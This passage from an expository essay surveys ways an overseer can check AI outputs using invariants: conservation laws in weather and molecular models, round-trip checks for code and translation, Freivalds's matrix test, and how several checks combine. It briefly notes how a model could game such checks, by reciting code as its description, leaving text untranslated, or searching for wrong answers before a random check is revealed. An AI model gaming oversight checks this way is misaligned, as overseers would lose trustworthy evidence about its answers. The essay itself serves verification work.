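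| Quantity | When it stays constant | What the overseer must otherwise account for |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum of the carts | No outside force acts on them | Friction and other outside forces |
| Kinetic energy of the carts | The collision is elastic | Heat |
| Dry air in the whole atmosphere | Over the days covered by a forecast | Nothing |
| Water in the whole atmosphere | Only when evaporation and precipitation match | Evaporation and precipitation |
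| Energy of simulated atoms | Nothing heats, cools or pushes them | Energy exchanged with the surroundings |

Computers also introduce small residuals. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested a simple formula for the forces between atoms that conserves energy exactly. For silicon, they measured an average mismatch between force and energy of 0.0000033 electronvolts per ångström with 64-bit numbers, and 0.0006 with 32-bit numbers, which required a coarser test. Neither mismatch is evidence of a fault in the formula, so an overseer needs a threshold above the test's own error.

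### Training on a residual instead of labels

Stewart and Ermon published an early demonstration about a decade ago. They filmed a pillow flying across the view of a laptop camera and trained a network to report its height in each frame, without giving it any correct heights. The only guidance came from the equation for free fall,

y = y₀ + v₀t − ½gt²,

where y₀ and v₀ are the unknown starting height and speed, and g is the known acceleration due to gravity. Training worked as follows:

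1. The network looks at five consecutive frames, one at a time, and gives a height for each.
2. The program subtracts the known gravity term. If the heights are right, the five results lie on a straight line.
3. It fits the closest straight line and adds the gravity term back. This gives a parabola with heights ŷ₁, …, ŷ₅.
4. The loss is the sum of the gaps between the network's heights and the parabola, Σ|f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ|.

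The parabola has two free numbers, so the five heights must satisfy three equations. A constant output fails because a flat line lacks the required curvature, and this network needed no extra term to prevent constant outputs.

They trained on 65 throws and compared the network's output for new images with heights they had marked by hand. The correlation was 90.1%, against 94.5% for a network trained on labels and 12.1% expected from random output. The labelled network had a slightly easier task, because it predicted heights in pixels and didn't have to allow for the pillow's distance from the camera.

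A correlation doesn't show whether the heights have the right scale or starting point. The free-fall equation printed in the paper omits the ½. If the training code did too, the network would have learned heights twice their true size without changing the correlation. A network could also satisfy the equation by adding an object's sideways position to its height, because a thrown object moves sideways at a nearly constant speed and the sum would still follow the required parabola. The high correlation suggests that the network mostly avoided this error.

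In another experiment, the network had to track a person walking across the frame, and the constraint was that the person moves at constant velocity over short periods. This is much weaker. If a set of positions satisfies it, so does the same set multiplied by any number, including zero. To prevent the resulting constant output, Stewart and Ermon added two terms:

- A reward for a larger standard deviation among the five positions, with a weight of 0.6. On its own, this would push the network towards infinitely large outputs.
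- A penalty for positions outside the range from 0 to 10, with a weight of 0.8.

With these terms, the correlation with the true positions was 95.4%. A network trained on labels scored 80.5% on the same test and 99.8% on its training images, because it had overfitted to a dataset of just 11 walks. The comparison also favors the label-free network, because the team chose the best scale and starting point for each walk before calculating the correlation.

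The team also tried a logical rule in place of a physical law. In images of video game characters, Mario always appeared when Peach did, and two networks had to learn which character was which. Answering "both present" every time satisfies the rule. The team added three terms to encourage answers that varied between images but stayed the same when an image was reflected, and learning failed if any of the terms was removed. They also made each network rely on one small region of the image. Otherwise, the Mario network could have satisfied the rule by answering correctly when Peach was present and giving the opposite answer when she was absent.

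### Balancing a power grid

Electricity grids offer a more practical case, because power must balance at every node of the network. Liu (2025), in *Neural Network Optimal Power Flow via Energy Gradient Flow and Unified Dynamics*, describes how to train a network on these equations instead of on thousands of solved examples. If F is the list of imbalances at all the nodes, the training loss includes

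V = ½‖F‖²,

which is zero only when every node balances.

A grid with n nodes has 2n unknowns, a voltage and a phase angle at each node. It also has 2n equations, because two components of alternating-current power must balance at each node. If an operator has already set how much each generator produces, there are about as many equations as unknowns. But Liu's network also sets the generators' output, which adds an unknown for each generator, and many answers then satisfy the equations.

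Suppose two power stations supply a town that needs 100 megawatts, and no power is lost on the way. Station A charges $20 per megawatt-hour and can supply up to 80 megawatts, while station B charges $30 and can supply all 100. Taking 50 megawatts from each station balances supply and demand and costs $2,500 an hour. Taking 80 from A and 20 from B also balances them and costs $2,200. The residual is zero for both plans, so Liu adds the cost of generation to the loss, with a weight that adjusts during training. The loss needs no penalty for voltages because the network's output is designed to keep them within their limits.

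An overseer can check whether a proposed plan balances by substituting it into the equations. To confirm that no cheaper plan exists, they also need a lower bound on the cost, like the upper bound on profit in the bakery problem.

### Weather models that gain or lose air and water

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional simulation. They typically predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, then use that as the input for the next prediction. They often beat conventional forecasts on standard scores, but their training usually includes no conservation law.

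Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured how far several models drift in ten-day forecasts starting on each day of 2020. HRES is the conventional model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and NeuralGCM combines neural networks with a solver for the equations of fluid flow. The table gives the average change per day, with water and energy measured relative to the trend in ERA5.

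| Model | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003% | −0.10% | −0.010% |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023% | −0.27% | −0.018% |
| GraphCast | −0.0031% | +0.18% | −0.002% |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001% | +0.02% | +0.003% |

Over ten days, GraphCast's forecasts lose about 0.03% of the world's dry air, which would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals out of nearly 1,000. This loss proves there is an error, but the error is too small to spoil a forecast. The rise in the forecasts' water content is more serious, at nearly 2% relative to ERA5 over the same period.

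The figures don't separate AI from conventional models neatly. HRES, a conventional model, loses energy faster than GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues explain that HRES's developers optimise it mainly for accuracy over days rather than for balanced long-term totals. NeuralGCM's near-perfect figure for dry air is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation used surface pressure from ERA5, and surface pressure largely determines the total mass of air.

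An overseer could check only the dry-air column before the weather happens. The other two compare a forecast with what ERA5 later recorded, because the available data didn't include evaporation and precipitation for every model. ERA5 doesn't balance exactly either, since its makers adjust it to fit observations.

Checking local equations can reveal errors that checking totals can miss. Away from the equator, the effects of pressure differences and the Earth's rotation nearly balance in large-scale winds. By day ten, winds in forecasts from another AI model, FuXi, departed from this balance by 29 m/s more than those in ERA5, compared with about 2 m/s or less for the other models. Yet FuXi had scored among the top models on WeatherBench 2, a standard benchmark for weather models.

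When a balance holds only approximately, a residual can also be too small. Some AI forecasts satisfied the balance between air pressure and gravity more closely than ERA5 did. Kasteleyn and colleagues suggest that the models had smoothed away real variation, although much of ERA5's imbalance comes from how its makers process the data.

### Forcing a forecast to conserve

To find out whether conservation improves accuracy, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained two versions of FuXi. One had no constraints. In the other, a program corrected the output after every six-hour step:

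1. It scaled the water content of the lower atmosphere to keep the mass of dry air constant.
2. It scaled precipitation to balance the water budget.
3. It scaled temperature to balance the energy budget, including sunlight and heat lost to space.

The corrections reduced the dry-air residual by 80% to 95% and the energy residual from around 10¹⁶ watts to 10⁹ watts. Rounding kept the residuals from reaching zero.

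Rain forecasts improved most. The unconstrained version scored about 20% worse than HRES one and two days ahead. The constrained version was only slightly worse than HRES for the first three days, then 5% to 7% better. The unconstrained version had predicted drizzle in deserts and other dry places. In the constrained version, false drizzle added to the global total, so the correction lowered rainfall elsewhere. This increased the training error, which taught the model to avoid predicting false drizzle.

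Forecasts of temperature, pressure and wind also improved, mostly from day four. The paper reports gains of 5% to 10% over HRES for such variables, but the unconstrained version also beat HRES, so the effect of conservation itself was smaller. The experiment compared only one trained model of each kind.

The conservation corrections did not reduce blurring; the two versions of FuXi lost fine detail at the same rate. AI models trained to minimise average error tend to smooth out small weather features, because a storm in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it should be and one where it shouldn't. Each forecast contains about 4.2 million numbers (five quantities at 13 heights and 65,160 points on the globe), and the three corrections constrain only global totals.

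Engineers can also apply such a correction without retraining. *WIND* (2026) describes a model that kept the mass of dry air fixed throughout a four-year simulation, with no loss of accuracy in short-term forecasts. Because the correction enforces that total, passing a check of it is no evidence that the model is accurate, as with a built-in symmetry.

### Forces that create energy

Molecular simulations work in much smaller steps. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. In an exact model, the forces come from an energy E that depends on where the atoms are, and each force points down the slope of that energy:

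F = −∇E.

A machine-learning potential can predict the energy and calculate the forces from its slope, or it can predict the forces directly. Direct prediction is two to three times faster, and *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* notes that it sometimes gives lower errors on benchmarks. But directly predicted forces are not guaranteed to be the slope of any energy.

If they are, moving the atoms around a loop and back to their starting positions takes no net work, just as a hiker who returns to the start has climbed as far as they have descended. An overseer can check the same property with small pushes. Pushing atom A to the right changes the upward force on atom B by some amount. Pushing B upwards by the same distance must then change the rightward force on A by that amount. If J is the table of all such responses and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, the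 mismatch is

λ = ‖J − Jᵀ‖ / (2‖J‖),

which is 0 for forces that conserve energy and 1 for forces with no energy-conserving part.

In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) tested this on liquid water. Their best direct-force model had a λ of only 0.004, and its average force error was about 30% higher than that of a matching energy-conserving model. In a simulation with no outside source of heat, the water stayed near its starting temperature under the energy-conserving model. Under the direct-force model, it heated up by about 7 degrees every trillionth of a second, fast enough to go from room temperature to boiling point in about 10 trillionths of a second. Tiny violations add up this way because each step starts from the result of the last one. Under ORB, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this water dataset, the water heated up ten times faster.

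A simulated thermostat can remove the excess heat but may hide the problem instead of solving it. With a thermostat that controlled only the total kinetic energy, ORB's average temperature was within about 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. Thermostats that acted on each atom separately avoided this only by interfering strongly with the atoms' motion, which slowed their diffusion about fivefold.

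Bigi and colleagues found a better remedy, which was to use fast direct forces for most steps and correct them with energy-based forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation, and the combined method ran only about 20% slower than direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops a similar method.

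Whether a violation matters depends on the use. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* is more favourable to direct forces than the earlier paper, with which it shares two authors. It argues that accurate direct-force models have almost no drawbacks for finding stable arrangements of atoms, because a model that closely matches energy-conserving forces must nearly conserve energy too. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that a model with separate networks for energy and forces was better at finding such arrangements than a leading energy-conserving model. These searches stop when the forces become small, so errors have less time to accumulate than in a long simulation.

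The law is still hard to learn from examples. A structure of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, so 4,005 pairs of responses must match, and engineers can't teach this by adding rotated or reflected copies to the training data, as they can with symmetries. Hänseroth and Dreßler compared two versions of ORB with the same underlying network. On a check of whether the forces match the slope of the energy, the version that predicts forces directly scored 0.21 out of 1, and the version that calculates them from the energy scored 0.82.

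The overseer also has to choose a check that suits the simulation. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) cautions against relying on energy conservation alone to judge simulations that have a thermostat or an outside driving force. Even in an isolated simulation, the total energy can rise because the time steps are too long, or because the energy jumps slightly when the program limits how many neighbours each atom has, so a rise doesn't always mean that the forces violate energy conservation.

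### Models that conserve energy and are still wrong

Hänseroth and Dreßler used the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula in which atoms repel each other at short distances and attract each other further apart, to test their method. It scored 0.99 across their fourteen checks, higher than any of the 64 machine-learning models, but they call it a poor description of any real material. It obeys the laws that every set of atoms must obey but contains almost nothing about how particular elements behave.

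They found a more troubling case when they trained an existing model further on 572 quantum calculations for a material with missing sulfur atoms. The simplest of their three training methods let every weight in the network change. It gave the lowest force error on new examples of the same material, and the resulting model passed the checks for rotation and energy conservation almost perfectly.

The team then simulated a different crystal, made of rings of sulfur atoms, at 300 kelvin. The original model and two of the three retrained versions completed 10,000 steps. The third retrained version, which had the lowest force error, heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and broke down at step 140. Conservation of energy doesn't prevent this, because stored energy can still turn into motion, and a model with the wrong energies can store far too much.

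Other checks had given a warning. One tested a limiting case: as a third atom moves away from two others, the energy that depends on all three being close must fall to zero. The model failed this check completely, although its forces still matched the slope of its energy.

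## Round trips: carrying the answer back to the question

Conservation laws fix only a few totals in an answer that may contain millions of numbers. For some questions, an overseer can check the whole answer by working backwards from it. If a system claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the factors and see whether they give 8,051. Write x for the question, f(x) for the system's answer and g for the reverse operation. The invariant is

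g(f(x)) = x.

How much a pass proves depends on who carries out g. A trusted inverse is a reverse operation, such as multiplication, that the overseer can carry out or verify without relying on the system. A pass proves much less if the overseer has to ask the same model or a similar one to work backwards, because a mistake in the reverse step can hide a mistake in the original answer.

### Trusted inverses

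Trusted inverses are most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to turn back into the question. No known method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but a laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly. If the question asks only for something that g turns into x, the check rejects every wrong answer, so this one invariant is a characterising set by itself.

Many questions ask for more than that, and g may lose the extra information:

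| Question | Reverse operation | A wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1,001 as a product of primes | Multiply the factors | 7 × 143, although 143 is 11 × 13 |
| A car starts 5 metres past a gate and drives away at 2t metres per second. How far from the gate is it after t seconds? | Differentiate the distance to get the speed | t², when the answer is t² + 5 |
| Find every solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | Substitute each solution | 2 alone, although 3 is also a solution |

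A second check fills each gap. A computer can quickly test whether each factor is prime. Setting t to zero shows that t² is wrong, because it puts the car at the gate instead of 5 metres past it. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so if 2 and 3 both pass, there are no others.

The overseer also has to check the answer against the original question rather than a later line of the working. To solve √(x + 2) = x, a system might square both sides, which gives x² − x − 2 = 0. Both 2 and −1 satisfy this new equation, but −1 fails in the original, because √(−1 + 2) is 1.

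### Freivalds's check

Sometimes the reverse operation is itself expensive. Suppose a system claims to have split a large matrix C into two matrices A and B whose product is C. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether AB = C without calculating AB:

1. Pick a list r of random digits, one for each column, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.
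2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject the answer if the two results differ.
5. Otherwise, repeat with a new r.

For matrices of this size, each trial takes at most three million multiplications, so 20 trials take 6% of the work of multiplying A and B.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry of AB is actually 50, so the claim that AB = C is wrong. There are four possible lists r:

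| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half of the lists expose the error here, and at least half will expose any error. Suppose AB and C differ in row i and column j. Each list r has a partner that differs from it only in the jth digit. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the ith entries of A(Br) and Cr, so the gap can't be zero for both lists. At least one list in each pair therefore exposes the error.

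A wrong answer passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and 20 trials with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty passes give at least 20 bits of evidence that AB = C.

Unlike most estimates of an invariant's power, this one depends only on the overseer's random choices, as in the linearity test, so it holds even for a wrong answer designed to pass. But the system must commit to its answer before the overseer reveals r, because otherwise it could search for wrong matrices that pass.

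### When a model works backwards

An overseer who can't read Swahili has no trusted way to turn a Swahili translation back into English. They can ask a model to do it and compare the result with the original English, but the model may make mistakes translating in either direction.

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time. Working backwards, it recovers the question from 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, or 1.6 bits of evidence, and raises the overseer's confidence in the answer from 80% to 92%. A failure lowers that confidence from 80% to only 36%, whereas with a trusted inverse it would prove the answer wrong.

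A wrong answer can lead back to the right question in several ways:

- Copying: a system that returns an English sentence untranslated will get the same sentence back.
- Errors that cancel: a system that takes a mile to be 1.5 kilometres converts 10 miles to 15 kilometres, and 15 kilometres back to 10 miles.
- Smuggled information: a bad translation might include the original English words in brackets, and the model can recover the sentence from those.

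The original can also leak directly into the return step, for instance if both steps happen in one conversation. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that sends 100 English sentences through 29 languages, prevents this by requesting the return translation separately, with no context.

### From code to a description and back

Round trips work better for code, because a computer can run the result. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, tested language models as follows:

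1. Give the model a piece of code and ask for a description of at most 128 characters.
2. Delete the code and put the description in its place.
3. Ask the same model to write code that fits the description.
4. Run the program's existing tests on the new code.

They repeated this for three descriptions of each piece of code. A model's round-trip score is the share of attempts that pass all the tests. Nobody has to write a correct description. The tests are a trusted way to compare the two pieces of code, although they can miss differences.

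A model might rewrite the code correctly without help from the description, because the surrounding code makes the missing part obvious. To measure this, the researchers replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." The table gives results for five of the seven models they tested on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The last column is the round-trip score minus the improvement they reported.

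| Model | Ordinary HumanEval score | Round-trip score | Score with no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

PaLM 2-S did no better with its own descriptions than without them, and most of Gemini Nano 2's score came from the surrounding code. DeepSeekCoder's descriptions made a large difference.

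Across the seven models, the correlation between round-trip and ordinary scores was 0.96 on both HumanEval and data-science problems. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.81, respectively. An overseer could therefore use round trips to rank models on code for which nobody has written test questions. Allamanis and colleagues did this with 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects and found that the scores of two Gemini models varied widely between projects.

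A correlation between models doesn't show how reliable the verdict is on a single answer. In one example, the first of three descriptions left out a condition, the second was right, and the third was wrong. The model wrote reasonable code for each description, and only the code from the second matched the original. The round trip therefore judged all three correctly, but this example was hand-picked.

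The method also needs tests that can detect a change. When the team picked pieces of code at random, they could delete about 40% of them without affecting any test result. They excluded these pieces because any replacement might have passed the tests.

A model that recited the code as its "description" would get a perfect score. The 128-character limit prevents this for long pieces but not short ones, and some pieces in the 58 projects had only 32 characters. Allamanis and colleagues consider recitation unlikely in models with ordinary training, but warn that models trained to maximise the round-trip score could learn it. They did find that some descriptions, more often those of short pieces, listed the operations one by one instead of explaining their purpose.

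### The dispute over round-trip translation

People have long judged translation software by translating a text into another language and back. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) tested whether this works. He put four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online systems. He used BLEU to compare each translation with a human one, and each back-translation with the original. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share.

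The correlation between the translation scores and the round-trip scores was −0.04. For two of the four texts, the system with the best translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip. A second experiment compared three easy texts with three hard ones. The easy texts got better translations, but the round-trip scores hardly differed. Somers concluded that round-trip translation was good for "absolutely nothing".

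He gave examples of both kinds of mistake. One system turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into "tit for tat". In the other example, "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

Somers explained that when these systems couldn't analyse a sentence, they translated it word for word. On the way back, each word turned back into the original, so the worst translations could get some of the best round-trip scores. BLEU made this worse because it rewards matching words even in a garbled sentence. With another word-matching score, the correlation in the first experiment was 0.61, which he still considered too low to be useful. He acknowledged that human ratings might give a different result.

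Later studies addressed both problems. *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) compared the meaning of the original and returned texts instead of their words. Its scores agreed with human judgments better than those of any entry in a 2019 competition for rating translations without a reference translation. Zhuo (2023) attributed the earlier negative findings to copying, which statistical translation systems do but newer neural ones don't. Without the copying, round-trip scores reflected translation quality even for the statistical systems.

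Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found a strong relationship between recent language models' round-trip scores and users' ratings of them. Six models translated texts from English into each of seven languages and back, and another model counted and weighed the errors in the returned texts. Ranking the six models by the share of texts with an acceptable score gave a correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' replies. Popular multilingual tests of mathematics and general knowledge had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with those ratings.

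With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only by swapping two neighbours. A random ranking would do at least that well once in 120 tries. But the six were three models, each with and without extended reasoning, so there were fewer than six independent cases. And LMArena users rate replies in general, not just translations.

Skorobogat and colleagues then made the task harder by sending texts through chains of four languages before returning to English. Gemini 3 Flash returned 97% of texts acceptably on chains of widely used languages, but only 59% on chains that included languages such as Quechua and Amharic, for which an overseer may struggle to find a human judge. The next-best model on those chains returned 32% acceptably. However, a bad result doesn't show which of the five translations failed.

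Skorobogat and colleagues also tested round trips on idioms, words with several meanings and other classic difficulties. The models' ranking stayed much the same, which they took as a sign that the method is robust. But both rankings come from round trips, so their agreement doesn't show that the translations in the middle were good. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that awkward phrasing or the wrong level of formality can disappear when the text is translated back.

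Correct translations can also fail a round-trip check. *SemMT* (2020), which used round trips to find bugs in translation software, points out that nouns in Chinese and Japanese have the same form in the singular and the plural. A good Chinese translation of "the dogs barked" may therefore return as "the dog barked". Translating into Chinese loses the number of dogs, just as differentiation loses the constant of integration.

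The early and late findings are compatible. Somers tested systems that fell back on reversible word-for-word translation and scored them by matching words, while the later researchers tested systems that rarely copy, or compared meanings instead of words. The newer results also mostly concern rankings based on many texts, where errors in individual verdicts can average out. A round trip gives much weaker evidence to an overseer who has only one important translation to check.

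### Rewarding a model for recovering the question

Engineers can also reward a model during training when its answers lead back to the question. But most questions can't be fully recovered from their answers. If a box holds 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, the total is 8, but nobody could work out the question from the 8 alone.

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) gets around this by hiding only part of the question. In the ball example, the model receives the total and the number of red balls and has to find the number of blue ones. If the total is correct, the result is 5. The method needs no answer key, because the hidden number was part of the question.

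In a harder example, a triangle's circumscribed circle has a radius of 13 and its inscribed circle has a radius of 6. The task is to find the product of two sides, given a further condition on the circles' centres. The model produced three candidate answers: 468, 108 and 312. One radius was then removed from the question, and the model had to recover it from each candidate. It succeeded 69.1% of the time with 468, the correct answer, and never with the other two.

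In such a triangle, the product is six times the two radii multiplied together, or 6 × 13 × 6 = 468. If the radius of 13 is missing, dividing 468 by 36 recovers it. A model that wrongly multiplied by four instead of six would get 312, and dividing that by 36 gives about 8.7 instead of 13. But if the model made the same mistake on the way back, it would divide 312 by 24 and get 13, so the errors would cancel. The reverse problem requires the same formula as the original, so people who couldn't have solved the original can't rely on the reverse to check the answer.

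She and her colleagues filtered the reverse questions to make the reward more reliable. They sampled several answers to each original question and kept a reverse question only if exactly one of those answers led back to the hidden number. Without this filter, the average gain from training fell from 7.3 to 3.7 percentage points for a small model and from 7.5 to 2.1 for a larger one. The filter doesn't guarantee that the one answer that works is correct.

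They measured gains in training and in choosing between finished answers:

| Use | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, four mathematics contests | Qwen3-4B | 67.9% | 74.4% |
| Training, four mathematics contests | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| Training, translation between 28 languages (COMET score) | Seed-X-7B | 87.0 | 89.1 |
| Choosing among sampled answers, two mathematics contests | Qwen3-4B | 68.4% | 77.7% |

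The result in the last row involved no training. The model produced several answers to each problem, and the program kept the one from which the model most often recovered the hidden number. The two contests together have 60 problems, so the gain is equivalent to five or six more correct answers.

The team also trained one model with the round-trip reward and another with the true answers to the same questions. After 600 steps, both were right about 35% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the reward was usually higher for correct answers, at least on questions that had passed the filter.

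For translation, the reward was the BLEU score between the original and the returned text. In principle, this also rewards a model for leaving text untranslated. The trained model evidently didn't learn to do this for everything, since its translations improved when compared with human ones. But the reward can also penalise good translations. If "the quick brown fox" is translated correctly into German but returns as "the fast brown fox", the score falls.

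She and colleagues cite other work from 2025 that uses similar rewards to match images with text and to train translators without paired examples. They consider open-ended tasks such as creative writing much harder. For these, they suggest hiding the theme or tone a user asked for and rewarding the model if it can recover it from the finished story. They haven't tested this, and a dull story with the right theme would pass.

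## How far several invariants together can fix an answer

A single check rarely settles whether an answer is right, but an overseer can often apply several. How much they prove together depends on whether the wrong answers that pass one check also tend to pass the others.

Suppose an overseer is 50% confident in an answer and has five checks, each of which passes 98% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The answer passes all five. If the checks are independent of one another, both for correct answers and for wrong ones, then 90% of correct answers (0.98⁵) pass all five, but only 7.8% of wrong ones (0.60⁵) do. The likelihood ratio is 11.6, and the overseer's confidence rises to 92%. If instead every check passes the same answers, the last four add no information, and confidence rises only to 62%.

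Most sets of checks fall between these extremes. Suppose 40% of wrong answers contain an error that none of the five checks can detect, and the rest have a one in three chance of passing any given check. Each check still passes 60% of wrong answers, but 40.2% of wrong answers now pass all five, so confidence rises to only 69%. Even if no correct answer ever failed a check, an unlimited number of checks that miss the same errors would raise confidence to only 71%.

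Each added soft invariant is another chance to reject a correct answer. If the checks are independent, nearly 10% of correct answers fail at least one of the five, and 45% fail at least one of thirty such checks. An overseer should therefore count failures instead of rejecting an answer at the first one. One failure in five checks lowers confidence in the answer from 50% to 26%, while failing a single check applied alone lowers it to 4.8%.

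### Why different kinds of check catch different errors

An invariant misses any error that doesn't affect what it compares, so two checks that compare similar things tend to miss the same errors. For example, turning a pawnless chessboard by 90 degrees and by 180 degrees are separate checks, but an engine that only counts the pieces passes both.

Checks of different kinds overlap less. Suppose an overseer doesn't know the formula for the area of a triangle with sides a, b and c. They can still state four conditions:

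- Order: the area doesn't depend on which side is called a.
- Units: the area has units of length squared.
- Limiting case: if c = a + b, the triangle is flat and its area is zero.
- Special value: a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is half of a 3 by 4 rectangle, so its area is 6.

The correct formula is √(s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c)), where s is half the perimeter. The table shows the four checks applied to some wrong formulas.

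| Proposed formula | Order | Units | Flat triangle | Sides 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab/2 | Reject | Pass | Reject | Pass |
| s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c) | Pass | Reject | Pass | Reject |
| 2√(s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c)) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Reject |
| 6(s − a)(s − b)(s − c)/s | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last formula passes all the earlier checks but is still wrong, and it fails another kind of check. If you cut a triangle in two, the areas of the pieces must add up to the area of the whole. For a triangle whose sides are all 2, the formula gives an area of 2 for the whole but only 0.80 for each half.

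Something similar happened with the forecasts described earlier, where enforcing the complement rule made violations of the conditional-probability rule worse.

### Estimating the overlap

An overseer can measure how much two checks overlap by running both on answers known to be wrong, either because someone planted the errors or because the questions have known answers. Suppose each check passes 60 out of 100 wrong answers. If the checks were independent, about 36 would pass both. If 55 do, then 55 of the 60 that pass the first check also pass the second. Assuming correct answers always pass both checks, passing the second after the first adds only 0.13 bits of evidence that an answer is correct, compared with 0.74 bits if the checks were independent.

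The size of the sample limits how much evidence the overseer can claim. If each of five checks passes one wrong answer in ten, one in 100,000 would pass all five if the checks were independent, which would give 16.6 bits of evidence. But if the overseer tries 300 wrong answers and none passes all five, this shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of such answers would pass. The overseer has then established about 6.6 bits, and the other ten depend on assuming independence.

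The assumption of independence has failed before in software engineering, where engineers sometimes compare the outputs of several programs written separately for the same task. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson as a warning that such programs may not be independent, and adds that all the versions may share a fault. An overseer who asks several AI models the same question faces the same risk, especially if the models learned from similar data.

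### How many relations a software tester needs

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how many metamorphic relations it takes to match a full test oracle, which gives the correct output for every input. They gave students with no testing experience three hours of training and then up to 90 minutes to write relations for each of five Java programs. The students produced 99 valid relations and 11 invalid ones. A trainer who knew the programs well could usually spot an invalid relation in less than a minute.

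The team used a tool to make over 4,700 copies of the programs, each with one fault. They scored sets of relations from 0, for catching only the faults that crash the program, to 1, for catching as many faults as the oracle. Every method had about 1,000 test inputs.

| Task of the program | Relations found | Average number needed to score 0.9 | Score of all relations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a point's nearest neighbours | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
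| Simplify a finite automaton | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Pack items into several knapsacks | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Multiply sparse matrices | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Cover a set with few subsets | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Scores above 1 are possible because the relations create new test inputs, some of which exposed faults that the oracle's random inputs had missed. The relations also uncovered three real faults in the original versions of the knapsack and matrix programs.

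Of the 99 relations, only 19 scored at least 0.9 alone, and 14 scored below 0.1. The weakest sets tended to contain relations about the same property of the program. To test whether variety helps, Liu and colleagues had four experienced testers group the relations they considered similar, then compared sets drawn from different groups with random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program, the varied sets caught significantly more faults and did so more reliably.

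The testers had no common definition of similarity, and for the automaton program they sorted the same 16 relations into anywhere from 4 to 13 groups. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose a more exact standard in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, which is that each test input should take part in at least k relations that require different things of the outputs. For example, one relation might require two outputs to be equal and another the second to be larger. In experiments on seven programs, test sets that came closer to this standard usually found more faults.

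Varied inputs also help. Ba and colleagues measured the code that only one run of a pair executes, and used this measure to help choose inputs for two database-testing methods. The methods found 41% more bugs than when ordinary code coverage guided the choice.

Liu and colleagues use an analogy to explain why so few relations are needed. Two different polynomials of degree n or less agree at no more than n points, so checking a few random points will almost certainly distinguish a wrong polynomial from the right one. But this check requires the correct value at each point, which an overseer doesn't have. A wrong function can also satisfy a relation everywhere.

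Their scores also measure whether a program has any fault, and one violation in about 1,000 runs is enough to reveal one. Three to six relations would probably prove much less about a single answer.

### The conformal bootstrap

In one well-known physics problem, general conditions determine the answer to several decimal places. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and neighbours tend to align. Above a critical temperature, the grid loses its overall magnetisation. Near that temperature, many quantities follow power laws, and the exponents are the same for real systems as different as certain magnets and water at its critical point. Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly.

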